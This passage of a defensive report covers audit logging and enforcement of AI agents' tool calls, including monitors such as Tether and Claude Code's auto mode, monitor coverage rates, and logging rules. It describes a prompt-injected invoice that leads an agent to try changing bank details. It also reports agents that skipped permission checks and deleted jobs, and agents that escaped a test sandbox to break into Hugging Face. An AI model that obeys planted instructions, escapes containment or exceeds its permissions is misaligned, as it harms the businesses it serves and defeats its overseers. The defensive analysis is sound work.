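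*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses rules about such combinations. One example has a tool that queries a database and another that updates projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each is acceptable on its own, but ToolGuardian denies a GitHub update that would send out records from the database.

The test covered decisions in 20 prepared scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. It applied the same policy in three ways: as logical rules, as ordinary program code and as instructions to a language model. All three got every scenario right. Without its rules about combinations, the program code got 16 right and wrongly allowed four multi-step workflows. The language model got 15 right without its explicit rules.

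Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios and the rules together, so a perfect score shows mainly that the software did what they intended. They didn't test a live agent under attack, so they have no attack success rate to compare with ToolFence's. They describe the delay from the logical rules as negligible compared with the time taken to analyse tools and consult a language model.

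ToolGuardian also examines tools before an agent may use them. In a test on eight malicious and eight harmless tools, it classified 14 of the 16 correctly based on their descriptions and their behaviour in trial runs, though it admitted all eight harmless tools only with restrictions. When it also analysed their source code, it classified only 13 correctly, because the rules rejected two harmless tools that contained powerful functions. A company that sets strict rules for new tools will therefore probably reject some that it needs.

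Rules about combinations become awkward when data passes through several files on its way out. Tether attaches labels to the data instead. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a sensitive inventory into the report file, and tries to upload the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows the first and blocks the second because copying gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. The label follows the data through any number of copies. If the agent itself reads a sensitive file, its working context also takes on the label, and so does anything it then writes.

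Tether assigns these labels cautiously. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed from the first to the second, even if it didn't. This avoids missing real leaks, but it also blocks some harmless work.

### General-purpose shell tools

These checks are easier if each tool does one thing. But many agents also have a shell, a tool that runs any command on a computer. Its only argument is the text of the command, so permission to use the shell can amount to permission to do anything the computer allows. Rules about the text are easy to get around because there are many ways to write the same command, and a short command can start a script that does something else.

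Tether checks a command's effects instead of its text. It runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system, holds back its network requests, and traces its system calls. If the policy permits the effects, Tether makes the file changes permanent and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. It blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs, or 4.7%. In 50 of the 74, the agent had edited protected files without being asked to, which a company might well want to know about. Another 17 were stopped over commands such as a search of the whole disk, which opens secret files even if nobody uses their contents.

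The perfect score covers only runs whose actions Tether could trace. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that relied on background processes or database queries, although Tether can block such processes and queries outright. They estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other need somebody to judge the content, for example because the agent put malicious code into a file it was allowed to edit, which no rule about files and connections would catch. They also refined their policy using recorded runs from the benchmarks, so the results may overstate how well it works.

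In a separate test, another agent tried to get past Tether in ten tasks. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts at first and in none after three rounds of repairs. The tracing slowed the experiments considerably, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

Even a 4.7% error rate could be a nuisance because attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a system with Tether's rates would stop that run and about 47 harmless ones.

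The invoice agent doesn't need a shell. If a developer wants it to convert scanned invoices into text, the company can provide a tool that does only that. With a shell and a key to the payment system, the agent could send its own requests directly, bypassing the gateway.

### Fixed rules and models that judge each call

Claude Code can't easily do without a shell, and it offers both fixed rules and a model that reviews tool calls. Users can write rules that allow, deny or require approval for particular tools and commands, and deny rules override the others. For example, a developer might allow the command that runs a program's tests and deny access to a file of passwords. The rules apply the same way every time, but they cover only cases that somebody anticipated.

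In auto mode, another model judges actions before they run, so the user has fewer decisions to make. The model can consider things that no rule covers, such as whether an action fits the task. According to Anthropic, auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes further than the user wanted.

Sistla and colleagues ran auto mode, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, on the same recorded runs as Tether:

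| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, default settings | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

With the written policy, auto mode raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more attacks. It didn't detect attacks hidden inside scripts with or without the policy, and it sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run. The totals combine two benchmarks with very different false alarm rates. With default settings, auto mode wrongly stopped 35.3% of harmless runs in one and 5.7% in the other.

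This comparison favours Tether because Tether's developers carried it out and used only runs that Tether could trace. The runs they left out included most of the attacks that require judging content, which is a model's main advantage.

The ToolFence experiments support the same conclusion, though less strongly. When a model judged every call, 7.0% of attacks succeeded and it took 3.6 times as long as with no defence. With the full system, 5.1% succeeded and it took 1.8 times as long. A model that judges calls therefore seems reasonable as a second check, but a poor replacement for rules that the company can state exactly. For the invoice agent, the ban on changing bank details should be a fixed rule. A model could still look for anything unusual among the permitted calls, such as an invoice for goods the company never buys, as long as it can only deny a call or send it to a person.

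### Asking people less often

The rules will still send some calls to a person, so consent fatigue remains a risk. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the requests they received, and that within weeks of release they were paying less attention to each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

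Better boundaries can make many permission requests unnecessary. Claude Code originally let the agent read files but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which the agent could write inside its workspace but had no network access by default, and the number of permission requests fell by 84%. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it worked. Interrupting helps only if the user notices a problem in time, which is difficult when the agent works quickly, and it is too late once the agent has released a payment.

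Since the agent can read invoices and draft payments without asking, the company could have managers review only the release of payments. Each approval request should include a note about anything unusual, such as an amount far above the supplier's normal invoices.

When an agent runs overnight, there may be nobody available to approve its tool calls. Jin and colleagues describe a scheduled task where the organisation must decide in advance which tools the agent may use. If the agent can't finish, the run fails visibly so that someone can investigate. The invoice agent could draft payments overnight and leave them for a manager to release in the morning. If an approval request expires without an answer, the enforcement point should deny the call.

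### When the policy service is down

Many organisations will want one service to make these decisions for all their agents. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) built such a service in *AgentGuard*. A developer adds about ten lines of code to an agent, and that code sends each tool call to a central server and carries out the server's decision. The server can apply fixed rules, consult a language model or ask a person. Its rules can use the agent's identity, the arguments, the destination and earlier calls in the session, so it can handle most of the checks described above.

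Luo and colleagues report no measurements of attacks stopped, tasks completed or time added. They also don't specify what the agent should do if it can't reach the server, which is a serious omission because every tool call depends on the connection.

If the agent's code denies calls during an outage, the company's invoices go unpaid until the server returns. If it allows them, the agent works unchecked, and an attacker can turn off the checks by overloading the server. During long outages, people are also tempted to set up a temporary direct connection, which may still be in place a year later.

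During an outage, the company can treat some tools differently from others. The agent could keep reading invoices under a saved copy of the policy, perhaps for an hour, while calls that draft or release payments wait. The saved copy would still allow any access that the company has revoked since saving it, which is a tolerable risk when the agent is reading invoices but not when it is moving money. If only the model that reviews calls is unavailable, the fixed rules can still apply, and a person can review the calls the model would have judged.

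An outage may also begin after the check, while the payment system is carrying out the call. ToolFence reserves one use of a permission before sending the call and keeps that use reserved if the outcome is unknown. If the invoice agent lost its connection while releasing the $8,400 payment, it could not try again until the company confirmed that the money never left.

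## Recording every decision, including denials

After a payment call times out, someone has to find out whether the money left, starting with the log. The agent's owner may use the same log to find grants nobody uses, and an auditor may use it to check whether the gateway applied the right rules all year. Nobody can recover a detail that the enforcement points did not record at the time, so the company has to settle what a decision record contains before the agent starts work.

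### A decision record, field by field

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, is a reasonable starting point. Its control AU-3 requires audit records to establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. The record "The payment system refused a request from the invoice agent at 09:42" would more or less meet all six requirements, but it wouldn't show what the agent tried to change or which rule stopped it. An optional extension of AU-3 mentions recording the access control rules that the system applied, and a company should treat this as compulsory for an agent.

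Suppose a clerk in the northern office starts an invoice run. The agent reads the fraudulent invoice, follows the small print and tries to change the supplier's bank details. The gateway denies the call and writes this record:

| Field | What it should contain | This denial |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | The next number in the gateway's sequence | 4817 |
| Time | When the gateway decided, in a standard time zone | 14 October 2026, 09:42:17 UTC |
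| Agent | The agent's own identity and its version | Invoice agent, release 3.2 |
| User | The person the agent is acting for | Clerk 0412, northern office |
| Tool | The system and the function | Payment system, change bank details |
| Arguments | The values in the call, or a hash of them | Supplier 2093; hash of the new account number |
| Decision | Allowed, denied or sent for approval | Denied |
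| Rule | The rule that settled the matter | Agents never change bank details |
| Policy version | The version in force at that moment | Version 12 |
| Approver | The person who approved or rejected the call | None; this rule permits no approval |
| Enforcement point | Where the decision took place | Gateway |
| Call ID | An identifier that every system uses for this call | 88041 |

The policy version matters because rules change. An auditor who reads this record next spring will want to compare it with the rules in force on 14 October, so the company also has to keep its old policies. If the gateway's rule had a typing error for three weeks, the company could use the version number to find the decisions it affected.

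The call ID links the decision to what happened next. The runtime assigns it when the model produces the call, and the gateway and the payment system copy it into their records. For an allowed payment, the auditor can follow the ID from the decision to the transfer. For this denial, the payment system should have no change recorded under ID 88041. If it does, the gateway recorded the denial but didn't enforce it.

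A field that doesn't apply should be marked that way instead of left empty. A nightly run has no user, for example, but an empty user field could also mean that the gateway failed to identify the clerk.

A call that needs approval produces more than one record. When the agent asks to release the $8,400 payment, the gateway first records that it sent the call to a manager. When the manager answers, the gateway writes a second record with the manager's name, the answer and the same call ID. If nobody answers in time, the second record is a denial, with the expired request as the reason. An approval record should also include a hash of the payment details the manager saw, so an auditor can check that the supplier, account and amount paid match what the manager approved.

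### Why the enforcement point should write the record

The gateway can write the whole record of a denial because it has the request, both identities and the matching rule. The agent's own reports aren't reliable, since a planted instruction that gets the model to try to change bank details can also make it omit the attempt from its summary. Even a model that hasn't been deceived receives only an error message after a denial, and the message may not identify the rule. The payment system can't record denied calls because they never reach it.

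Each enforcement point should therefore record its own decisions. The invoice agent's runtime currently records only the calls that ran, so it would also have to record each call it stops. A call that passes all three enforcement points would then leave three decision records with the same call ID. Anyone counting the agent's calls should count distinct IDs, because counting records would give up to three times the right number.

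The gateway should save its decision before it forwards an allowed call. If it crashes between the two steps, the log contains an allowed call that never ran, and someone can investigate. In the opposite order, a crash could leave a payment with no recorded decision. Saving first delays every call, though probably by much less time than a language model takes to choose its next step.

The gateway's account should be able to add records but not change or delete them, and the agent needs no access to the log. NIST also recommends that the people who administer access controls not administer the audit functions. Otherwise, a developer could loosen the rule on bank details for an hour and then delete the records from that hour.

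### Detecting deleted records

If the gateway numbers its records, a jump from 4816 to 4818 shows that one is missing. But someone who can delete a record can probably renumber the others too.

A hash chain makes this harder. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the data gives a completely different fingerprint. The gateway calculates each record's hash from the record's contents together with the hash of the record before it:

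*hash of record 4817 = H(hash of record 4816, contents of record 4817)*

The hash of record 4818 depends on the hash of record 4817, and so on to the end of the log. If somebody deletes record 4817, an auditor who recalculates the hash of record 4818 from what remains will get a different value from the stored one. The auditor will also find a mismatch if somebody changes "denied" to "allowed" in record 4817.

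An intruder who controls the entire log could alter a record and recalculate every hash from there on, or delete the last hundred records and leave a valid chain. To make either change detectable, the gateway can regularly send its latest record number and hash to another system with different administrators. If it sent the number 5000 and the matching hash at noon, the first 5,000 records must still produce that hash whenever an auditor checks. Records written since the last hash was sent are unprotected, so sending one every minute is much better than sending one a day. The company could also regularly move the logs themselves to a different system, as described in AU-4(1), an optional NIST control.

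A gap doesn't always mean tampering, because the gateway may crash after assigning a number but before saving the record. If the company runs several copies of the gateway, each needs its own sequence and chain. Claude Code's event numbers start again from 0 whenever the program restarts. According to Anthropic, a resumed session can therefore contain the same number twice.

Numbers and hashes cannot reveal an event that no system recorded. If the company added a hash chain to its runtime's log today, the chain would pass every check, but the log would still contain no denials.

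### Limiting what the log reveals

The arguments are the most useful part of a denial record but the riskiest to store. They may contain account numbers, employees' names, or a password that the model found in a file, and more people may have access to the log than to the payment system. AU-3(3), an optional control in NIST's catalogue, limits the personal information in audit records to items that the organisation identified in a privacy risk assessment.

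Storing a hash of an account number is safer than storing the number, but an ordinary hash gives weak protection. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a thief with a copy of the log could hash every one and look for a match. Anthropic leaves a hash of an organisation's settings out of Claude Code's records by default because someone could recover a short policy the same way. A keyed hash solves this by mixing in a secret that the company keeps apart from the log. The company can still see that three denials involved the same account, but a thief without the secret can't test guesses.

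The company's bank can't trace a fraudster from a hash, though, so the company could encrypt the full arguments and keep them in a separate store that only a few investigators can open. If the hash chain covers only the keyed hash of the arguments, the company can later delete the full text without breaking the chain.

The company can then set different retention periods, perhaps two years for decision records and 90 days for the full arguments. The decision records have to last longer because an auditor may not start on a financial year until it is over. The company shouldn't rely on the agent's own files instead. Claude Code, for example, deletes its local session transcripts after 30 days by default.

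A denied call can also contain text written by an attacker. If the company uses an AI tool to summarise suspicious events in the log, an instruction planted in the call's arguments could reach that tool. The tool should have permission only to read the log, and a person should check the original record before dismissing an alert.

### If the log stops working

The gateway may lose its connection to the log, or the log's disk may fill up. The company then has to decide whether the agent should keep working without a record.

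Stopping the agent when the disk is full protects the evidence, but it lets an attacker halt the company's payments by sending hundreds of invoices with forbidden instructions until the denials fill the disk. If the agent keeps working, the attacker can fill the disk first and then attempt the fraud without being recorded.

NIST's control AU-5 requires each organisation to alert designated people within a set time and lets it choose any further actions. The examples range from shutting the system down to overwriting the oldest records. Tarleton State University's version of the control, *AU-5*, permits either. Overwriting keeps the system running, but an attacker could erase a record by creating enough harmless events to push it out.

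Two optional NIST controls offer intermediate options when audit logging fails. AU-5(4) calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced set of functions, unless another log is available. AU-5(5) calls for the organisation to provide that other log, which can be simpler than the main one.

While the gateway can't reach the main log, it could save the invoice agent's records on its own disk. The agent could continue reading invoices, since a late record of a read does little harm. Calls to draft or release payments should wait until the gateway has saved a record somewhere that would survive a crash. If the disk fills up, the agent should stop.

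The gateway should always enforce a denial, such as refusing a change of bank details, even if it can't record it. Software doesn't always behave this way, because a logging error can interrupt the program that makes the decision. Claude Code, for example, lets an organisation run its own script, called a hook, before a tool call to check the call against a policy, record it, or both. According to Anthropic, if the script crashes, times out or has a misspelled file path, the call normally continues to the ordinary permission checks. To make a failed script stop the call, the organisation has to set the "onFailure" option to "block".

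A broken log can also be mistaken for a period with no activity. The gateway could write a harmless test record every few minutes, and a separate system could alert someone when those records stop arriving.

### What three products record

Redpanda's *Review the Audit Log* is the documentation for a platform that includes a gateway for agents' tool calls. Claude Code and Claude Cowork send their records to a monitoring system that the customer chooses. None of the three guarantees a log without some setup, and their records of a denied call differ:

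| | Claude Code | Claude Cowork | Redpanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording requires | Setting up an export | An administrator to set up an export | Audit recording to be on for the deployment |
| Record of a denied call | A decision event, with no result event | A decision event | An event with the outcome "denied" or "partial" |
| Tool details | Hidden by default | Always included | Sometimes redacted, shortened or left out |
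| Explanation of the decision | A general source, such as settings or the user | A general source, such as settings or the user | The policy behind the decision |

Claude Code creates a tool-result event when a tool finishes running, so a call that it rejects never produces one. A separate tool-decision event records whether Claude Code accepted or rejected the call. The word "result" may mislead administrators into collecting only tool-result events, which would leave all denials out of the log.

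If the company ran its invoice agent on Claude Code with the default settings, the decision events would also be hard to use. Tools from a server the customer has set up are all logged as "mcp_tool", without their arguments, so a denied change of bank details would look the same as a denied payment to a stranger. An administrator can turn on an option that adds the server and tool names, but the fields Anthropic lists in the decision event for these tools still don't include the arguments. The full arguments are recorded in the result event, which a denied call never has, so the fraudster's account number may be missing from the exported log.

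The company can probably fill this gap with the hook that runs before a tool call. That hook receives the call's arguments, and the call's identifier matches the one in the decision event, so the company can join the two. The PermissionDenied hook covers much less. According to Anthropic, it runs only when the model that reviews calls in auto mode denies one. It doesn't run when a fixed rule denies a call, another hook blocks it or the user refuses it. Neither hook runs for a call with invalid arguments, because Claude Code rejects the call earlier.

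The decision event also leaves the reason for a denial unclear. Its source field reads "config" both when a deny rule matched and when Claude Code's request for permission failed because of a technical fault. An organisation can choose to record a hash of its centrally managed settings, which shows whether two machines run the same policy. The hash could serve as a policy version, but it doesn't identify the rule that matched.

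The user field depends on how people sign in. In an ordinary session with a Claude account, Claude Code records the developer's identity. If it connects with an API key, its records identify only the installation and the session unless the organisation adds developers' names.

A settings file in a code repository can also stop Claude Code from exporting its events, unless the administrator's settings or certain other settings already specify where to send them. A developer who downloads the repository might not notice that the export is off. The company can prevent this by configuring the export in its managed settings.

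Cowork includes users' prompts and tool details in every export, so customers have to filter out what they don't want to keep. According to Anthropic's documentation, if an organisation restricts Cowork's network access and doesn't allow the address of the organisation's monitoring system, Cowork drops the events without a warning, even if everything else is set up correctly.

Redpanda's record comes closest to the one for the invoice agent. It shows the agent's name, the person responsible for it, a correlation ID, and the result of each check in order. An auditor can see, for example, that an access policy permitted a call but a later check on the call's data blocked it.

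Redpanda also states that its log omits successful calls that set up a session, list the tools or keep the connection open, and records these calls only if they fail or a policy blocks them. This keeps the log readable, but nobody can tell from it which tools a server offered the agent on a particular day.

Certain internal calls bypass the policy, and Redpanda labels them "allowed by internal-caller exemption; no policy evaluated". Counting them with the other allowed calls would exaggerate how much the policy checked. Redpanda marks a call as partial when it affects several resources and the policy denies only some of them, such as one payment in a batch of ten. A search for denied calls alone will miss these partial denials.

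Redpanda also records each time someone reads the log. This is a sensible precaution because the log contains many names and payment details. These records could also reveal an employee who keeps checking the log to see whether anyone has noticed a particular denial.

### Which rules require records of denials

The rules on logging are mostly older than AI agents, and few of them mention denied attempts directly:

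| Rule | Who it applies to | What it requires or recommends | Does it name denied attempts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AU-2 | US federal agencies and many of their contractors | Choose which events to log and justify the choice | Only as an example, "failed accesses" |
| NIST AU-3 | The same | Include six kinds of information in each record | No, but it requires the outcome |
| NIST AU-5 | The same | Alert someone when logging fails | No |
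| NIST AU-12 | The same | Produce records of the chosen events | No |
| PCI DSS 10.2 | Organisations that handle payment card data | Log specified events | Yes, "invalid logical access attempts" |
| ISO/IEC 27002, control 8.15 | Organisations that choose to follow it | Produce, store, protect and analyse logs | Yes, as a recommendation |
| SOC 2 criteria | Service providers that undergo a SOC 2 examination | Monitor systems for signs of attacks and errors | No |
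| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Make the system able to record events automatically | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | Keep the logs for at least six months | No |

NIST's AU-2 control has the organisation choose which event types to log, AU-3 sets what the records contain, and AU-12, which STIGViewer's *Audit Record Generation* reproduces, requires the system to produce records of the chosen types. "Failed accesses" appears in the discussion of AU-2 but not in the requirement, so an agency could leave denied tool calls off its list without violating the control's wording. But AU-2 also requires the agency to explain why its chosen events are adequate for investigating incidents. Omitting denied calls would be hard to justify for an agent that handles payments, because they may be the only trace of an attack.

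Agencies can extend these rules to their suppliers. The U.S. Department of Education's *Audit and Accountability Standard* (2024) binds its contractors and external service providers as well as its staff. Companies may use the catalogue voluntarily, according to NIST's *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5* (2020).

NIST plans guidance on applying these controls to single agents and groups of agents through its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The project took its current name in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". NIST has so far released an outline only for predictive AI, so agencies have to work out for themselves how "failed accesses" applies to an agent.

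PCI DSS is the payment card industry's security standard. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE AU-2*, which maps requirements between standards, lists its item 10.2.1.4 as "Log invalid logical access attempts". A tool call that a gateway denies seems to fit that description, although the item was probably written for logins and files. If the invoice agent pays suppliers by bank transfer and never handles card data, the standard doesn't cover it.

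ISO/IEC 27002 is a guide to security controls, and companies usually seek certification against a related standard, ISO/IEC 27001. The guide's section on logging suggests recording both rejected and successful attempts to access systems and data. This is the closest any of these texts comes to an authorization log, but it is advice, so a company can depart from it for a good reason.

A SOC 2 report contains an independent accountant's opinion on a service provider's controls. The law generally doesn't require one, but business customers often ask for it. The SOC 2 criteria set objectives, and the company chooses controls to meet them. If the company tells its auditor that the gateway logs every denial, the auditor can test that claim, even though the criteria don't require such a log.

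The EU AI Act imposes its logging duties only on high-risk systems. Annex III lists most of these, including systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore probably high-risk, while one that pays suppliers' invoices probably isn't. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended law, the Act also covers providers based outside the EU if they put AI systems on the EU market.

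Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers a system's ability to record events. A blog post, *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), summarises these as events relating to risks and modifications, monitoring after the product is on sale, and the system's operation. A denied attempt to do something dangerous seems to relate to risk. The Act doesn't state this, so a provider (the company that develops the system) could argue that a call that never ran presented no risk.

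None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the date for systems in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of regulated products, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The six-month retention period in Articles 19 and 26 is a minimum, and it is too short for a yearly audit. If the company kept its records for only six months, it would delete the record of the 14 October denial by mid-April, possibly before an auditor had started on that financial year.

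## What an audit cannot establish when denials are missing

Suppose an auditor asks for every denied attempt by the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details between July and September. The company finds none in the gateway's log or in the central log that collects the payment system's refusals. The agent may not have tried to change any bank details in that period, but the lack of recorded denials doesn't prove that.

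### Three histories behind an empty log

At least three different histories would leave the same records:

| What the agent did | Denials on record | Bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Never tried to change them | None | Unchanged |
| Tried, and the runtime blocked the call | None | Unchanged |
| Tried over a direct connection to the payment system, and succeeded | None | Changed |

The runtime doesn't record the calls it stops, a direct connection bypasses the gateway, and the payment system forwards only its refusals.

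The company can mostly rule out a successful change to an account number by phoning suppliers and comparing their numbers with the ones on file. It should also check the accounts it paid, in case someone changed a number and later changed it back. These checks work because a changed number would not match the supplier's. They would not reveal whether the agent had read invoices it was not supposed to read, because reading leaves nothing to compare.

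An audit that only checks account numbers can't show whether the runtime blocked any attempts. If it blocked a dozen, the company should find out who is sending the fraudulent invoices before one gets through by a route that nothing blocks.

### How much silence tells an auditor

How far an empty log should reassure an auditor depends on how reliably the system records attempts. Let *n* be the number of forbidden attempts and *r* the probability that any one of them leaves a record. If each attempt is recorded or lost independently of the others, the probability that all of them go unrecorded is:

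*P(no records) = (1 − r)^n*

| Probability of recording an attempt | One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.001 | Practically 0 |
| 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a recording rate of 0.9, three attempts would leave an empty log once in a thousand cases, and with a rate of 0.63, about once in 20. If the system never records denials, the log is empty whatever the agent did, so the auditor learns nothing from it.

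The 0.05 in the table is the probability of an empty log if there were three attempts, not the probability that there were three attempts, which also depends on what the auditor believed beforehand. Suppose the auditor considered only two possibilities, no attempts and three attempts, and thought them equally likely. With a recording rate of 0.63, an empty log would lower the probability of three attempts from 50% to about 5%. If fraudsters had targeted the company before and the auditor started at 90%, the same empty log would lower it only to about 31%. With a recording rate of zero, an empty log would not change the probability in either case.

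An empty log is also much better evidence against many attempts than against one. At a recording rate of 0.63, a single attempt goes unrecorded 37% of the time, and one successful change of bank details is enough to lose a large payment. The rate may be lower for successful attempts, because attempts are more likely to succeed on routes without checks, which often have no log either.

Recording rates can be close to zero in practice. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists how much of the company's internal AI use is read by its offline monitors, which are models that look for harmful behaviour after the event. One monitor reads 25% of the impactful tool calls from common coding agents but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that involves tools. If the monitor selects calls independently, it has a 42% chance of reading none of three harmful calls at the higher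 rate and a 99.4% chance at the lower one. At 0.2%, an agent would have to make about 350 harmful calls before the monitor had an even chance of reading one of them, and the monitor might still not recognise that call as harmful.

The auditor can't interpret an empty log without estimating what share of denied calls get recorded. The company can estimate this by deliberately making forbidden calls and counting how many appear in the log.

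### When attempts are lost together

The formula assumes that the system loses each attempt independently of the others. This is often false for an agent, because similar attempts tend to take the same path.

Suppose the gateway or the payment system stops 63% of the forbidden calls in a company's tests and always records them, while the runtime stops the other 37% and never records them. The average recording rate is 0.63. If a fraudster sends three invoices with the same small print, the agent will probably make three nearly identical calls, and the same rule will stop all of them, so the company will have either three records or none. If the fraudster's calls are as likely as the test calls to be stopped by the runtime, the probability of an empty log is 0.37, rather than the 0.05 (0.37³) it would be if each call were recorded independently.

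More attempts don't make the campaign easier to detect. If the fraudster sent 100 invoices, the formula would give a probability with more than 40 zeros after the decimal point, but the true figure would still be 0.37. An auditor who trusted the average would be almost certain that no such campaign had taken place, even though more than a third of such campaigns would leave no trace.

Losses can also cluster in time. If the log stops working for one week in August and the fraudster sends every invoice that week, a high average recording rate for the quarter is irrelevant. The auditor should therefore ask for each path's recording rate and the dates when each log was working. In this example, no path has the average rate of 0.63, because each path's rate is either one or zero.

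### An agent found only through the damage

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged this employee's use of AI nor covered it with its offline monitors. The agent started sub-agents that ran without permission checks and were also unmonitored, because of old instructions that nobody had revisited. One of them deleted a large number of jobs (programs queued or running on the cluster).

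Anthropic found the agents because the jobs were gone. It believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this without a record of what the sub-agent was doing. A mistake would need clearer instructions or narrower permissions, while a deliberate deletion would raise doubts about the model, which other employees also use.

This case supports the claim that a forbidden or harmful act can succeed without leaving a record. It doesn't show what is lost when a denial goes unrecorded, because no enforcement point denied anything. The discovery depended heavily on the kind of harm, because people notice when their jobs disappear. If the sub-agent had copied a sensitive file instead, Anthropic might still not know about it.

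Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the sub-agents from skipping the permission checks. But *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company as admitting that offline monitoring on such clusters "still doesn't cover all employees and all usage". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) reports that the company has expanded this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

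### Whether the block worked all year

An auditor checking whether the ban on changing bank details operated throughout the year can use denials as evidence that it worked on particular dates. If the gateway denied such a call on 3 July, 19 August and 22 September, the ban worked on at least those three days.

Without records of denials, the auditor has the policy file, a list of configuration changes and perhaps the results of a test. The policy file shows that the company had written the rule, but not that anything enforced it. A test in November shows only that the rule worked at that time.

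Denials alone show that a rule was on only at the times they occurred. If someone switched off the rule for a week in August and nobody attempted a forbidden call, the list of denials would look the same as if the rule had stayed on. Records of allowed calls help fill these gaps. When the gateway allows a payment draft on 12 August and records policy version 12, the auditor can see that it was applying the policy that day. The invoice agent's runtime records no decisions, so it provides no such evidence.

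A control and its record sometimes fail together. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a setting that had disabled both a safety filter on contractors' chats and the logging of what the filter flagged. An auditor who looked only for recorded failures would have found none.

### A sample from an incomplete list

Auditors rarely read every record. They take the full list of events, which they call the population, and examine a sample. If the sample is random and the list is complete, they can draw some conclusions about all the events from the results.

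Suppose the gateway recorded 40 denials during the year, and the auditor checks 25 of them and finds them all correct. This is decent evidence about the gateway's 40 denials, but not about the calls that the runtime denied, because none of those could have been in the sample, even if the auditor had checked all 40.

The missing denials may well differ from the recorded ones. For example, a mistake in the runtime's rules might block every draft to suppliers whose names contain an accent, without recording those denials. The company would pay these suppliers late, and the auditor's sample would still contain no errors. The company also can't use the list alone to estimate how many denials are missing, since a list of 40 could be complete or could be 40 out of 400.

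### Signs of repeated attempts

A single denied request to change bank details may come from a careless supplier who wrote to the wrong address. Five such denials in two weeks almost certainly mean fraud if the invoices name five different suppliers but give the same new account number. The company can see this pattern only if it has most of the records and can match the account numbers. Keyed hashes of the numbers are enough for matching.

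Anthropic is moving toward keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because a series of requests can be harmful even when each one looks harmless. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has seen attackers use stolen accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. Anthropic has an interest in justifying this retention, and the requests it describes were not denied. But the same reasoning applies at least as well to denied requests, which have already broken a rule.

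An incomplete log may also make a campaign look like an accident. If the runtime stopped four of the five attempts and the gateway recorded only the fifth, someone reading the log would probably blame a careless supplier.

### Who made the attempt

A useful record connects an attempt to a particular agent, user and task. OpenAI had trouble making that connection in July 2026, when its agents left the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately switched off.

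In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that many of its research workloads used the same credential for an internal server that supplied software packages. A log that identifies callers only by credential can't distinguish workloads that share one. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July.

OpenAI and Hugging Face at first investigated the same incident separately. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents kept their files.

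The connection came from matching details that both companies had kept. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, OpenAI concluded that its own testing was responsible roughly a week after the agents' reported escape, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

With the invoice agent, the same question could arise within one company. If two clerks start runs on the same morning and the runtime blocks a change of bank details without recording it, nobody can later work out whose batch contained the fraudulent invoice. The invoice stays in its folder, where the next run can process it again.

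### How far an incident reached

Once the company finds the denial of 14 October, it will want to know when the attempts began, which suppliers' names the fraudster used and whether any attempt succeeded. If every enforcement point had recorded its denials since January, the company could say that the first attempt was on 14 October, but as things stand it can only say that this is the first attempt on record.

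Records of denials are especially useful for showing where an intruder was stopped. In the Hugging Face incident, one OpenAI agent obtained temporary credentials for a machine and used them to read information about it. The agent then tried to list resources across the wider system and to read stored secrets, and Hugging Face's controls denied both attempts. An investigator with a record of these denials knows what the agent was trying to reach and that these attempts failed. If the log contained only the successful reads, the investigator would have to consider whether the secrets had leaked too. The company might then replace hundreds of passwords unnecessarily, or wrongly decide not to replace them.

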